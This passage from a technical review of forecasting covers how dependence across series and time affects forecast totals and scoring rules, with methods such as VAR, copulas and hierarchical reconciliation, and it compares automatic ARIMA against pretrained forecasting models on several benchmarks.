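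Small correlations matter when there are many series. With 100 series and a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the total is 2.4 times what it would be under independence, so a 95% interval that assumes independence covers 58% of outcomes.

If a decision depends on a single total, the easiest solution is to run auto.arima on that total, because its past values already reflect the correlation. But ten shops can form 1,023 groups, and if each group has its own model, the forecast for a group generally won't equal the sum of the forecasts for its shops.

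Kolassa objected to using the normal distribution for individual products, but acknowledges that normal forecasts and a set of covariances directly give the quantiles for higher levels of a hierarchy.

### Totals over several days

The same problem arises with a single series when a decision covers several dates. Suppose daily demand follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8. Unexpectedly high demand on Monday raises expected demand for the rest of the week, so the errors in a forecast made on Sunday are correlated across days.

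For a seven-day total, an error on the last day counts once. An error on the day before counts 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times, one on the day before that 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 times, and so on up to 3.95 times for the first day. The standard deviation of the weekly total is therefore

$$10\sqrt{1^2 + 1.8^2 + 2.44^2 + \dots + 3.95^2} = 77.1$$

Treating the seven days as independent gives a standard deviation of 38.4 for their total, and the 95% interval based on it covers only 67% of outcomes. Adding the daily quantiles is equivalent to using a standard deviation of 100.5.

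In this case the fitted ARIMA model contains the missing information. The program can simulate 10,000 possible weeks and add up the seven days in each. The 97.5% quantile of these totals is the stock needed for a week. The information is lost only if the user keeps the daily quantiles and discards the model.

Kolassa points out that how a shop combines daily forecasts over the days between deliveries can affect its stock. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that models that treat successive periods as independent usually underestimate how long a series will stay above a threshold.

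### Why averaged pinball loss misses the problem

For $n$ series and a quantile level $\tau$, the averaged pinball loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_\tau(q_i,\,y_i)$$

Each term of the quantile loss compares one quantile forecast with one outcome, and no term involves two series. The three planners in the warehouse example use the same quantiles for each shop, so they get the same loss whatever the outcomes. More data would not distinguish the planners. The same is true of CRPS.

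The M5 competition avoided this by scoring the totals in Walmart's hierarchy as separate series. Under that approach, the planner who assumed independence would have a poor loss for total demand. However, it tests only the totals included in the scoring.

### The energy score and the variogram score

Researchers who want to evaluate a whole joint forecast usually use one of two scores, both defined by Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. The energy score extends CRPS from single numbers to vectors:

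$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert$$

Here $y$ is the vector of outcomes, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. Lower scores are better.

In the earlier shop example, demand on each of two days is equally likely to be 90 or 110. If demand turns out to be the same on both days, the energy score is 7.1 for a forecast of equal demand on the two days, 8.5 for a forecast of independent days, and 12.9 for a forecast of 90 on one day and 110 on the other, in either order. CRPS is 5 on each day for all three.

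The energy score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true joint distribution achieves the best expected score. In practice, errors in the marginals often affect it more than errors in the dependence between series. For two of the warehouse's shops, the expected energy score is 8.81 for the true joint distribution and 8.84 for the forecast that assumes independence, a difference of 0.3%. Shifting one shop's forecast by a single unit worsens the score by about as much.

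The variogram score compares the gaps between series instead:

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i - y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}|X_i - X_j|^p\Bigr)^2$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are usually all 1, and $p$ is often 0.5. Positively correlated series tend to stay closer together than independent ones, so the gaps between series reflect their dependence. For the same two shops, assuming independence makes the expected variogram score 4.8% worse.

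The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so a wrong forecast can score as well as the correct one. If every forecast is 50 units too high, the gaps between series stay the same, and so does the score. Errors in spread and correlation can also cancel out. Suppose demand at each of ten shops has a variance of 100, and the correlation between any two shops is 0.3. The gap between two shops then has a variance of 2 × 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 140. A forecast with no correlation and a variance of 70 for each shop gives the same gap variance, so it gets the same variogram score as the correct forecast. But it would put the standard deviation of total demand at 26.5 instead of 60.8.

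Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weakness is. Ziel and Berk argue that a small change in a score says little unless it is compared with the score's random variation. In a significance test that makes this comparison, the energy score detected wrong dependence comparably well. However, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that, on financial data, the energy score generally separated good models from bad ones less well than its rivals, while the variogram score with $p = 0.5$ had the lowest error rate. The study recommends using several scores.

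A shuffle test can show whether a score responds to dependence in a particular dataset. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes one for weather forecasts. The researcher randomly reorders the simulated values at each station and scores the forecasts again. The reordering preserves every marginal distribution but destroys the correlation between stations, so if the score hardly changes, it can't show whether the correlation was right.

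### How much dependence improves the scores

The cleanest experiments keep every marginal distribution fixed and change only the dependence. Choi, Jang and colleagues did this for 14 multivariate tasks in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026), using marginal forecasts from three pretrained models (Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2). They estimated the dependence from past data and generated 100 future paths for each forecast. The table shows the percentage improvement over assuming independence.

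| Dependence added | Energy score | Variogram score across series | Variogram score across time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 2.65 | 0.00 | 21.64 |
| Across series | 0.02 | 4.71 | −0.02 |
| Both | 2.52 | 4.69 | 21.61 |
| Both, copied from past rank patterns | 1.79 | 3.92 | 20.06 |

Modelling correlation across series improved the relevant variogram score by almost 5% but barely changed the energy score, much as in the two-shop calculation. If only the energy score had been reported, correlation across series would have appeared not to matter. However, adding both kinds of dependence improved the variogram score across series on only 11 of the 14 datasets.

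All three models already used the other series to produce their marginal forecasts, and adding dependence still helped. Using information from other series therefore does not replace a joint distribution.

In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 94 tasks with a model that generates whole paths. Their score combines six measures, including the accuracy of the forecast total, the maximum and the date when a series first crosses a threshold. A score of 0 matches seasonal naive, and higher is better. The model's own paths scored 0.552. Shuffling the same values so that the days were independent lowered the score to 0.467. Rebuilding the paths with a one-parameter autocorrelation estimated from each series' history raised it to 0.532, recovering most of the loss.

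Yao and colleagues report variogram scores, which assess forecasts of the dependence between series, on 35 multivariate tasks. TimesFM-3 scored 0.1452 with independent series and 0.1415 with correlations estimated from past data, an improvement of 2.5%. PathFM scored 0.1407, which was not clearly better. Toto-1.0, an older model that simulates its own paths, scored 0.2008, much worse than TimesFM-3 with independent series.

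None of these experiments started from ARIMA forecasts, so the exact percentages may not apply to ARIMA. Ignoring dependence causes a loss whichever model produces the separate marginals, but the size of the loss depends on how correlated the errors are.

### Vector autoregression

The classical way to model several series together is a vector autoregression, in which each series depends on the recent past of all of them:

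$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a vector of $n$ series, each $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of coefficients, and the errors in $\varepsilon_t$ can be correlated with one another. In the website example, one entry of $A_1$ would capture the effect of traffic on the next week's sales. Simulating the model gives joint paths across series and time, so it addresses both losses.

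The difficulty is the number of parameters. The model has $n^2p$ autoregressive coefficients, $n$ constants and $n(n+1)/2$ variances and covariances.

| Series | Lags | Vector autoregression | Separate autoregressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 165 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 265 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 25,150 | 400 |

A vector autoregression with ten series and two lags has 21 coefficients in each equation, compared with 3 in a separate model. Five years of monthly data leave 58 usable observations. If the other series contain no useful information, the 18 extra coefficients raise the expected squared error of a one-step forecast by at least 18/58, or 31%. With 600 months of data, the increase would be about 3%.

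Analysts can reduce this penalty by setting most of the links between series to zero or shrinking them towards zero. They must also be careful when differencing series that drift together, such as the prices of one product at two shops. The gap between such series tends to close, and differencing both series removes this information, while a vector error-correction model keeps it.

### Adding dependence to separate ARIMA models

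An analyst can instead keep the separate ARIMA models and estimate only how their errors are related:

1. Run automatic ARIMA on each series and line up the past one-step errors by date.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix of these errors.
3. For each future period, draw a vector of errors from a multivariate normal distribution with that covariance matrix.
4. Feed each series' errors through its own model, which produces one joint future for all the series.
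5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 10,000 times and calculate the total, or whatever else the decision depends on, in each simulated future.

This leaves the marginal forecasts unchanged, so their pinball loss stays the same apart from simulation noise. It recovers the joint distribution but does not use the information in other series' past values.

Correlation between the models' errors is a better guide to what separate models miss than correlation between the original series. For example, two ice-cream shops both sell more in summer, so their sales are highly correlated. If each shop's model predicts the summer peak correctly, the remaining errors may be almost independent.

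Simulation also handles longer horizons correctly. If errors in the same period have covariance $\sigma_{12}$ and errors in different periods are uncorrelated, the covariance between the two series' $h$-step forecast errors is

$$\sigma_{12}\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\psi_{1,k}\,\psi_{2,k}$$

where the psi weights describe how long an error affects each series. Suppose one series is a random walk, the other is an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The forecast errors have a correlation of 0.6 one step ahead but only 0.33 ten steps ahead. By then, the random walk has accumulated many old shocks that the autoregression has forgotten. An analyst who applied the one-step correlation to every horizon would overstate the later dependence.

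#### Copulas

A multivariate normal distribution is unsuitable if the marginal distributions are skewed or describe counts. A copula describes the dependence separately from the marginals, so the two can come from different models. The marginals can have any shape, including the negative binomial. To use a Gaussian copula, the program draws a vector of correlated standard normal values, converts each to a probability, and takes the corresponding quantile of each series' forecast. For example, a draw of 1.28 becomes a probability of 90%, so the simulated value for that series is its 90% quantile.

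In a Gaussian copula, extreme values in two series become almost independent as they become more extreme, unless the correlation is perfect. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a Student-t copula to avoid underestimating how often extremes occur together.

Copulas can also restore dependence over time when a model outputs only marginal quantiles. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, used a Gaussian copula in which the correlation between two future dates $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, with $\rho$ set to each series' past autocorrelation. On M4's daily series, this generated paths 3.7 to 100 times faster than simulating one step at a time, with similar or better variogram scores. A fitted ARIMA model does not need a copula for this because it already specifies the dependence over time.

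A better copula can bring further gains. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, chose the dependence structure that scored best for wind-speed and temperature forecasts at different places. This improved the energy score by 1.1% to 2.0% and the variogram score by 5.5% to 8.0% over the strongest existing methods.

#### Joint resampling

Joint resampling avoids estimating a correlation matrix. For each future period, the program picks one past date at random and uses every series' forecast error from that date. If a heatwave once made sales at eight of the ten shops exceed their forecasts, the simulation can reproduce that pattern. Bootstrapping each series separately would lose the dependence between them because it would draw their errors from unrelated dates.

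The method preserves skewness and unusual patterns of dependence, but it needs a long history, as does resampling the errors of a single series. The simulation cannot produce a combined shortage one step ahead that is worse than the worst in the data. Picking individual dates also breaks up runs of turbulent periods, though resampling blocks of consecutive dates preserves some of them.

A related method, the Schaake shuffle, keeps each series' forecast values but reorders them to match the ranks seen on past dates. Choi and colleagues list it in the last row of their table, where it did slightly worse than the Gaussian copula.

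### Reconciling a hierarchy

When some series are totals of others, separate forecasts usually disagree. Suppose the models forecast 100 units for each of two shops and 220 for their total. Reconciliation adjusts all three forecasts so that they add up. A common method, minimum trace (MinT), calculates

$$\tilde{y} = S\,(S^\top W^{-1}S)^{-1}S^\top W^{-1}\,\hat{y}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ contains the original forecasts, $S$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that forms every series by summing the shop series, and $W$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. More accurate forecasts get more weight.

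In the example, suppose all three forecast errors have a variance of 100 and are uncorrelated, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The shop forecasts add up to 200 with an error variance of 200, and the direct forecast of the total is 220 with an error variance of 100. The direct forecast therefore gets twice the weight, so the reconciled total is 213.3 and each shop's forecast rises to 106.7. The error variance for the total falls from 100 to 66.7.

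The procedure extends to joint distributions. If the errors are normal, there is an exact formula. Otherwise, the R toolbox described in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) can reconcile each simulated set of forecasts in turn. Reconciliation makes the forecasts add up, but information about how the series are correlated has to come from $W$ or from the simulated sets.

Estimating $W$ is difficult, but MinT always narrows the prediction intervals, which is justified only if $W$ is known. In *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) developed a Bayesian version called t-Rec, which widens the intervals to account for uncertainty about $W$. The intervals also widen when the original forecasts disagree strongly. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for one-step forecasts of tourism.

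| Data | Series | Past periods | MinT | t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, monthly | 27 | 30 to 60 | 83% | 88% |
| Australia, monthly | 105 | 55 | 88% | 91% |
| Australia, monthly | 105 | 110 | 91% | 93% |
| Australia, quarterly | 84 | 25 | 86% | 91% |
| Australia, quarterly | 84 | 40 | 87% | 92% |

For the quarterly Australian data, $W$ has 3,570 separate entries, and the shorter history has only 25 quarters to estimate them from. Even t-Rec leaves the intervals too narrow. The original forecasts came from ETS, but ARIMA forecasts would have the same problem because MinT would also estimate $W$ from their past errors.

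### What neural models produce

A neural model can learn from thousands of series and still forecast each one separately. It can also use other series as inputs without producing a joint distribution.

| Pretrained models | Use other series as inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex | No | Marginal quantiles |
| Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, Toto-2.0, TiRex-2 | Yes | Marginal quantiles |
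| Sundial | No | Paths for each series |
| PathFM | Yes | Joint paths across series and time |

The models in the first two rows, like ARIMA, cannot give the distribution of a total across series. They also cannot give the distribution of a weekly total for a single series, which a fitted ARIMA model can, because their quantiles are for single days.

Many forecasting models produce only marginal forecasts. Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified 53 models published up to October 2025 and found that only 11 produced sample paths. The original Chronos was one of the 11, but its developers switched to quantiles in later versions and reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts. Most benchmarks score only point forecasts and marginal distributions, so modelling dependence does little to improve a model's score.

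Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to generating joint paths. PathFM generates 32 of them in about 52 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, although Chronos-2 produces quantiles in 22 milliseconds. Joint paths can still have poor marginal distributions. For example, PathFM's 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes with 512 paths.

Other neural models learn the dependence between series separately from the marginals. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) combines a neural model for each marginal with a copula learned by another network. The copula does not depend on recent data, so it cannot adapt if the series become more closely related in a crisis.

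### When separate models are the better choice

With many series and short histories, much of the estimated dependence is noise. Suppose a retailer has 24 months of data on 100 products whose forecast errors are independent. About 250 of the 4,950 product pairs will have an estimated correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 by chance. With more series than observations, some combinations of products will also appear to have no risk.

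How much errors in the estimated correlations matter depends on how the analyst uses them. For a simple total, the covariance matrix of past errors gives exactly the same variance as summing the errors on each date and taking the variance of those sums. The noise in individual correlations largely cancels out. With 24 observations, the estimated standard deviation of the total is typically wrong by about 15%, whether there are ten series or a hundred. Even a rough estimate of the dependence is much better than assuming independence, which makes the standard deviation 48% too low in the warehouse example.

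Vector autoregression and MinT are more vulnerable because they use estimated relationships to change the forecasts themselves. Shrinking the correlations towards zero makes them more stable but can make the intervals for the total too narrow again. If shrinkage halves the warehouse's correlation to 0.15, the standard deviation of the total falls to 48.5 and the 95% interval covers only 88% of outcomes. Shrinking towards the average correlation would avoid this bias.

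A shortage of data limits flexible neural models too. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, cautions that a model can generate joint paths without having estimated them accurately from a short sample. Relationships between series can also change. *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context* (2026) notes that univariate models remain strong benchmarks, usually because models that use other series are more sensitive to such changes.

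The same study examined how Chronos-2 weights the series in a group. The learned weights helped when the group contained different sensors recording at the same time, but when it contained examples from other periods, forecasts were worse with the learned weights than with a plain average.

Separate models are also enough when each decision depends on one series at one date, such as how much of a perishable product one shop should order for tomorrow. For decisions about shared stock or reserve capacity, a practical compromise is to keep the separate ARIMA forecasts and resample their past errors jointly, which adds no coefficients to the models.

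## How automatic ARIMA scores against pretrained forecasting models

Automatic ARIMA is now usually compared with pretrained forecasting models. The best of these clearly outperform it on the broadest recent benchmark, by a larger margin on quantiles than on point forecasts. The margin shrinks, and automatic ARIMA sometimes scores better, when a series covers several seasonal cycles or the test data are too new to have been used in training.

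### How a pretrained model forecasts

Automatic ARIMA estimates a few coefficients from one series. A pretrained model is a large neural network already fitted to a huge collection of other series. It forecasts a new series without further fitting, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

Google released TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model, on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion observations, including Wikipedia page views, Google search counts and synthetic series. The model rescales a new series, cuts it into patches of 32 observations and passes them through a transformer, the type of network used in language models. For each future period it outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the median is the point forecast. The user doesn't supply orders or a season length.

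These quantiles don't have to be symmetric or follow a normal distribution. But TimesFM-3 gives no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so a shop that wants to stock to the 97.5% quantile can't get it from the model. Most of the quantile comparisons below use the same nine levels, so they miss the tails, where ARIMA's normal assumption can cause the largest errors.

### A test on simulated series

Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared TimesFM-3 with StatsForecast's AutoARIMA and other classical methods on 7,200 simulated series, none of which could have been in any model's training data. They used nine known processes and four series lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), with 200 series for each combination of process and length. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

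They fixed the processes, methods and tests in a written protocol before producing any forecasts. This safeguard is limited because the protocol file dates from only 22 minutes before the first forecast and no outside registry recorded it. But none of the protocol's five predictions fully held, which suggests that nobody wrote them to fit the results.

The table gives the average MASE for the shortest and longest series.

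| Process | AutoARIMA, 24 values | TimesFM-3, 24 values | AutoARIMA, 200 values | TimesFM-3, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, one lag | 1.485 | 1.417 | 1.266 | 1.254 |
| One autoregressive and one moving-average term | 1.708 | 1.675 | 1.374 | 1.383 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 5.275 | 4.656 | 4.195 | 4.297 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.284 | 1.321 | 0.886 | 1.161 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.574 | 1.152 | 0.626 | 0.689 |
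| Sudden jump in level | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.083 | 1.142 | 0.994 | 0.933 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.939 | 0.694 |
| Autoregression with changing variance | 1.372 | 1.321 | 1.190 | 1.200 |

With 24 observations, TimesFM-3 had lower error than AutoARIMA on seven of the nine processes. With 200 observations, AutoARIMA had lower error on six, though several of the gaps were tiny.

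TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and significantly worse in 9. The other 16 showed no significant difference, but the test could rarely detect a gap smaller than about 6%, so the two methods may not be equally good in those cases.

AutoARIMA was the only classical method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat. Against the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA, TimesFM-3 won 27 of the 30 significant comparisons. Theta and ETS sometimes failed badly on the seasonal processes, which made the average worse.

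### Seasonal series with two cycles and with four

Length mattered most for the seasonal ARIMA process, which has a season of 12 periods.

| Observations | Seasonal cycles | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.029 | 2.284 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 4 | 1.021 | 1.014 | 1.295 |
| 96 | 8 | 1.005 | 0.886 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 16 to 17 | 1.053 | 0.886 | 1.161 |

With four or more cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. With two cycles, its error was 2.22 times that of seasonal naive, the best method in that case. AutoARIMA had not selected a seasonal model for any of the 200 series, although the researchers had set the season length to 12. R's auto.arima also selected no seasonal models and did slightly worse, with a MASE of 2.87.

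The search rules explain this. Two seasons are too few for a seasonal difference, and the auto.arima code also limits P and Q to the number of observations divided by three times the season length, rounded down. For 24 monthly observations, that is 24/36, which rounds down to zero, so every permitted model is non-seasonal. Seasonal naive avoids this problem because it estimates no parameters.

The ratio of 2.22 depends on seasonal naive being given the correct period. In a later version of the experiment, which drew parameters at random, the classical methods had to detect seasonality with a test that cannot run on only two cycles of data. Seasonal naive then lost its advantage, and AutoARIMA's worst ratio to the best method was only 1.58, although its own error with two cycles had hardly changed.

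AutoARIMA knew the seasonal period and TimesFM-3 had to infer it, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested whether this explained AutoARIMA's lead on longer seasonal series. When they gave TimesFM-3 the position in the yearly cycle as a regressor, its error rose in seven of eight cases, so the missing information doesn't explain the gap, at least in that form. AutoARIMA also kept its lead with random parameters and heavy-tailed errors. Outliers reduced the lead, leaving AutoARIMA ahead at only two of the three longer lengths, by 15% and 5%.

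TimesFM-3 was more consistent than AutoARIMA. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while AutoARIMA's reached 2.22 times. Other pretrained models had worst ratios about as high as AutoARIMA's or higher, at 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

### What choosing the orders costs

The simulation also shows how much accuracy AutoARIMA loses by choosing its own orders, because it includes ARIMA models given the true orders, with only the coefficients estimated. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's error was 10% to 14% higher than theirs.

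On the one-lag autoregression, an ARIMA model given the true orders had a MASE of 1.351, compared with 1.417 for TimesFM-3 and 1.485 for AutoARIMA. The model with the true orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 cases where an ARIMA process generated the data. Much of AutoARIMA's weakness on short series therefore comes from its search for the orders rather than from the ARIMA family. Nobody knows the true orders of a real series, so the gap between AutoARIMA and the model with the true orders is the most a better search could gain.

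### Intervals in the simulation

Averaged over the whole design, AutoARIMA's 80% intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes and TimesFM-3's covered 81.4%. AutoARIMA's average is close to 80% only because large errors cancel. Its coverage was 71% for ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift and 72% for the exponential smoothing process, but 99% for the series with a jump in level.

In that last case, the jump of ten standard deviations inflates the estimated error variance, as the one-off reform did in the earlier example. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 86% of the actual values and were about half as wide as those of the classical methods. Averaged over the four lengths, its point error on this process was only about 4% lower than AutoARIMA's, but its Winkler score was 40% lower.

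A further run extended the forecasts to 48 steps. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals over all nine processes. It also shows each method's worst ratio to the best method, excluding the process whose growth levels off.

| Steps ahead | AutoARIMA coverage | TimesFM-3 coverage | AutoARIMA worst ratio | TimesFM-3 worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 76.0% | 78.8% | 2.11 | 1.31 |
| 13 to 24 | 73.9% | 77.4% | 1.60 | 1.39 |
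| 25 to 48 | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.41 | 1.80 |

Both methods' intervals become less reliable further ahead, and AutoARIMA's are too narrow at every horizon. But its point forecasts degrade less at long horizons.

TimesFM-3 failed worst on the excluded process. After a series had grown and settled near 200, the model forecast a fall to 128 by step 48. Its MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast. Two other pretrained models also forecast a decline. Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not establish why, and a network with 330 million parameters has no equivalent of an ARIMA coefficient to inspect.

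### Intermittent demand

Intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values were zero, looked like TimesFM-3's clearest win only when simple benchmarks were left out. The table gives ranges over the four series lengths. RMSSE is a version of MASE based on squared errors, so it rewards forecasting the mean.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Scaled pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | none |
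| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | 0.341–0.380 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 |
| Mean and quantiles of past demand | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | 0.282–0.314 |

TimesFM-3 beat AutoARIMA on MASE because its median forecast was close to zero, and always forecasting zero sales scored even better. A shop that ordered according to either forecast would keep running out of stock. AutoARIMA had lower squared error, but the difference disappeared when TimesFM-3's point forecast was the average of its nine quantiles instead of the median.

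For quantile forecasts, TimesFM-3's pinball loss was about 15% lower than that of the classical methods, whose intervals assumed a normal distribution and so put probability on negative sales. But using the quantiles of past demand as the forecast gave a slightly lower loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. AutoARIMA's loss was high because its forecast distribution had the wrong shape, which can be corrected without a pretrained model. The simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, which is the most favourable case for past quantiles.

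### M4 series and recent economic data

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so the study also used 1,000 monthly series from M4, most of them long. With up to three forecast dates per series, AutoARIMA had a MASE of 0.923 and TimesFM-3 had 0.914, with no significant difference. The gap in pinball loss was a little wider, at 0.374 for AutoARIMA and 0.363 for TimesFM-3. Averaging the quantiles of Theta, ETS and ARIMA gave a pinball loss of 0.365, almost as good as TimesFM-3.

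When the researchers cut the histories short, AutoARIMA fell behind again. The table gives the MASE for M4's official test period.

| History supplied | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.175 | 1.046 | 12% |
| Last 48 months | 1.019 | 0.961 | 6% |
| Last 96 months | 0.979 | 0.942 | 4% |
| Everything (median 281 months) | 0.939 | 0.929 | 1% |

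On M4, AutoARIMA did not repeat the 21% to 24% lead it had on simulated seasonal ARIMA data. Real series mix trend, seasonality and irregular movements, and rarely follow an ARIMA process exactly. M4 is also an old public dataset, so a pretrained model may have learned from it.

A third test reduces that risk by using 101 monthly US economic series. The methods received data up to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026.

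| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Scaled pinball loss | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.241 | 91% |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.229 | 86% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.245 | 80% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.242 | 84% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 0.381 | 91% |

AutoARIMA had the lowest mean MASE of the ten methods in the full comparison, but the difference from TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. The two methods' medians were close, and much of the difference in means came from a few series where TimesFM-3 extended recent movements too far, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

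AutoARIMA loses its lead when the forecasts are scored by pinball loss. TiRex had the lowest loss, 5% below AutoARIMA's, and AutoARIMA's intervals were too wide for this period. The sample is small, at 101 series, and economic series tend to move together, so it provides less independent evidence than 101 unrelated series would.

It is also easier to rule out training on the test data for some models than for others. TimesFM-3 was released after the test period ended, so ruling it out depends on Google's documentation, where the latest stated cut-off for real-world training data is November 2023.

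### fev-bench

The broadest evidence comes from *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks built from 96 datasets, ranging from electricity prices and server loads to shop sales and hospital admissions. A model's skill score is calculated by dividing its error on each task by that of seasonal naive, taking the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks and subtracting it from 1. A skill score of 20% means the model's error is typically 20% lower than seasonal naive's.

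AutoARIMA scores 21.3% for quantiles and 11.6% for point forecasts. Both scores are relative to seasonal naive, whose quantiles are crude and easy to beat, so the higher quantile score doesn't show that AutoARIMA's quantiles are better than its point forecasts. Comparing AutoARIMA directly with other models removes that effect. For example, Chronos-2's quantile skill is 47.3%, so AutoARIMA's typical loss is (1 − 0.213) / (1 − 0.473) = 1.49 times as high. The last two columns apply this calculation to each model.

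| Model | Quantile skill | Point skill | AutoARIMA's quantile loss compared with the model's | AutoARIMA's point error compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 49% higher | 37% higher |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 37% higher | 26% higher |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 36% higher | 27% higher |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9% | 26.5% | 29% higher | 20% higher |
| Combination of four statistical methods | 20.7% | 16.4% | 1% lower | 6% higher |
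| AutoETS | −26.8% | 2.3% | 38% lower | 10% lower |

AutoARIMA trails every pretrained model in the table by more on quantiles than on point forecasts. It has the best quantile skill of the statistical methods. AutoETS has reasonable point forecasts, but its quantiles are much worse than those of seasonal naive.

GIFT-Eval, another widely used benchmark, also includes AutoARIMA as a baseline. It covers 97 tasks from 55 datasets and scores both point and quantile forecasts, but none of its tasks include regressors.

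### A study in which statistical methods led

Olivares and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September 2025. They retrained four neural networks on 1.58 billion retail series and some synthetic ones, then tested them on 15 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions. They report that AutoARIMA and a combination of four statistical methods led on 11 of the 15. The statistical methods' weighted averages were better by 8.2% on scaled CRPS and by 20% on MASE.

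The count of 11 looks too high. In the table of CRPS scores, at least one retrained network beats both statistical methods on six datasets or more, although three of those margins are only 0.001 or 0.002. The statistical methods seem to have led on most of the datasets, often narrowly.

The study also used its own networks rather than the models that people download. The training series came mainly from retail, while the test sets contain many economic and demographic series. This kept the test data out of training but made the training data less relevant to the test. The result is good evidence that a model pretrained on a huge dataset will not necessarily beat ARIMA, but it is weaker evidence about Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3, which the study did not include.

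### Test data seen in training

The same study scored the published version of an earlier TimesFM model, which had been trained on M4. The table gives its CRPS relative to AutoARIMA's, calculated from the published scores. Negative numbers mean TimesFM did better.

| Frequency | M4 (used in training) | M3 | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | −31% | −9% | −16% |
| Quarterly | −22% | −3% | +28% |
| Yearly | −27% | −8% | +9% |

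TimesFM's advantage over ARIMA is largest at every frequency on M4, the data its developers had used. The competitions also differ in other ways, so this exposure may not explain the whole pattern, but without the M4 results TimesFM seems to improve on ARIMA only modestly and unreliably.

Exposure does not always produce this effect. Chronos-Bolt Small, also trained on M4, did worse than AutoARIMA on the monthly series. The original Chronos models were trained without the final 18 months, which are the official test period, and training on a series' earlier values helps less than training on the test values.

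Test data that pretrained models were not trained on are scarce. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a 2025 survey by Meyer and colleagues, which found that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data. It also found that a 0.1% overlap between training and test data could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

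fev-bench asks developers to declare any overlap between their model's training data and the benchmark's tasks, then replaces the model's results on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's scores. This affects 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. Leaving out Moirai-2.0 and dropping every task that overlapped with any remaining model's training data did not change the ranking of the other models. Declared overlap therefore doesn't explain AutoARIMA's deficit on fev-bench, though the system depends on honest and complete reporting.

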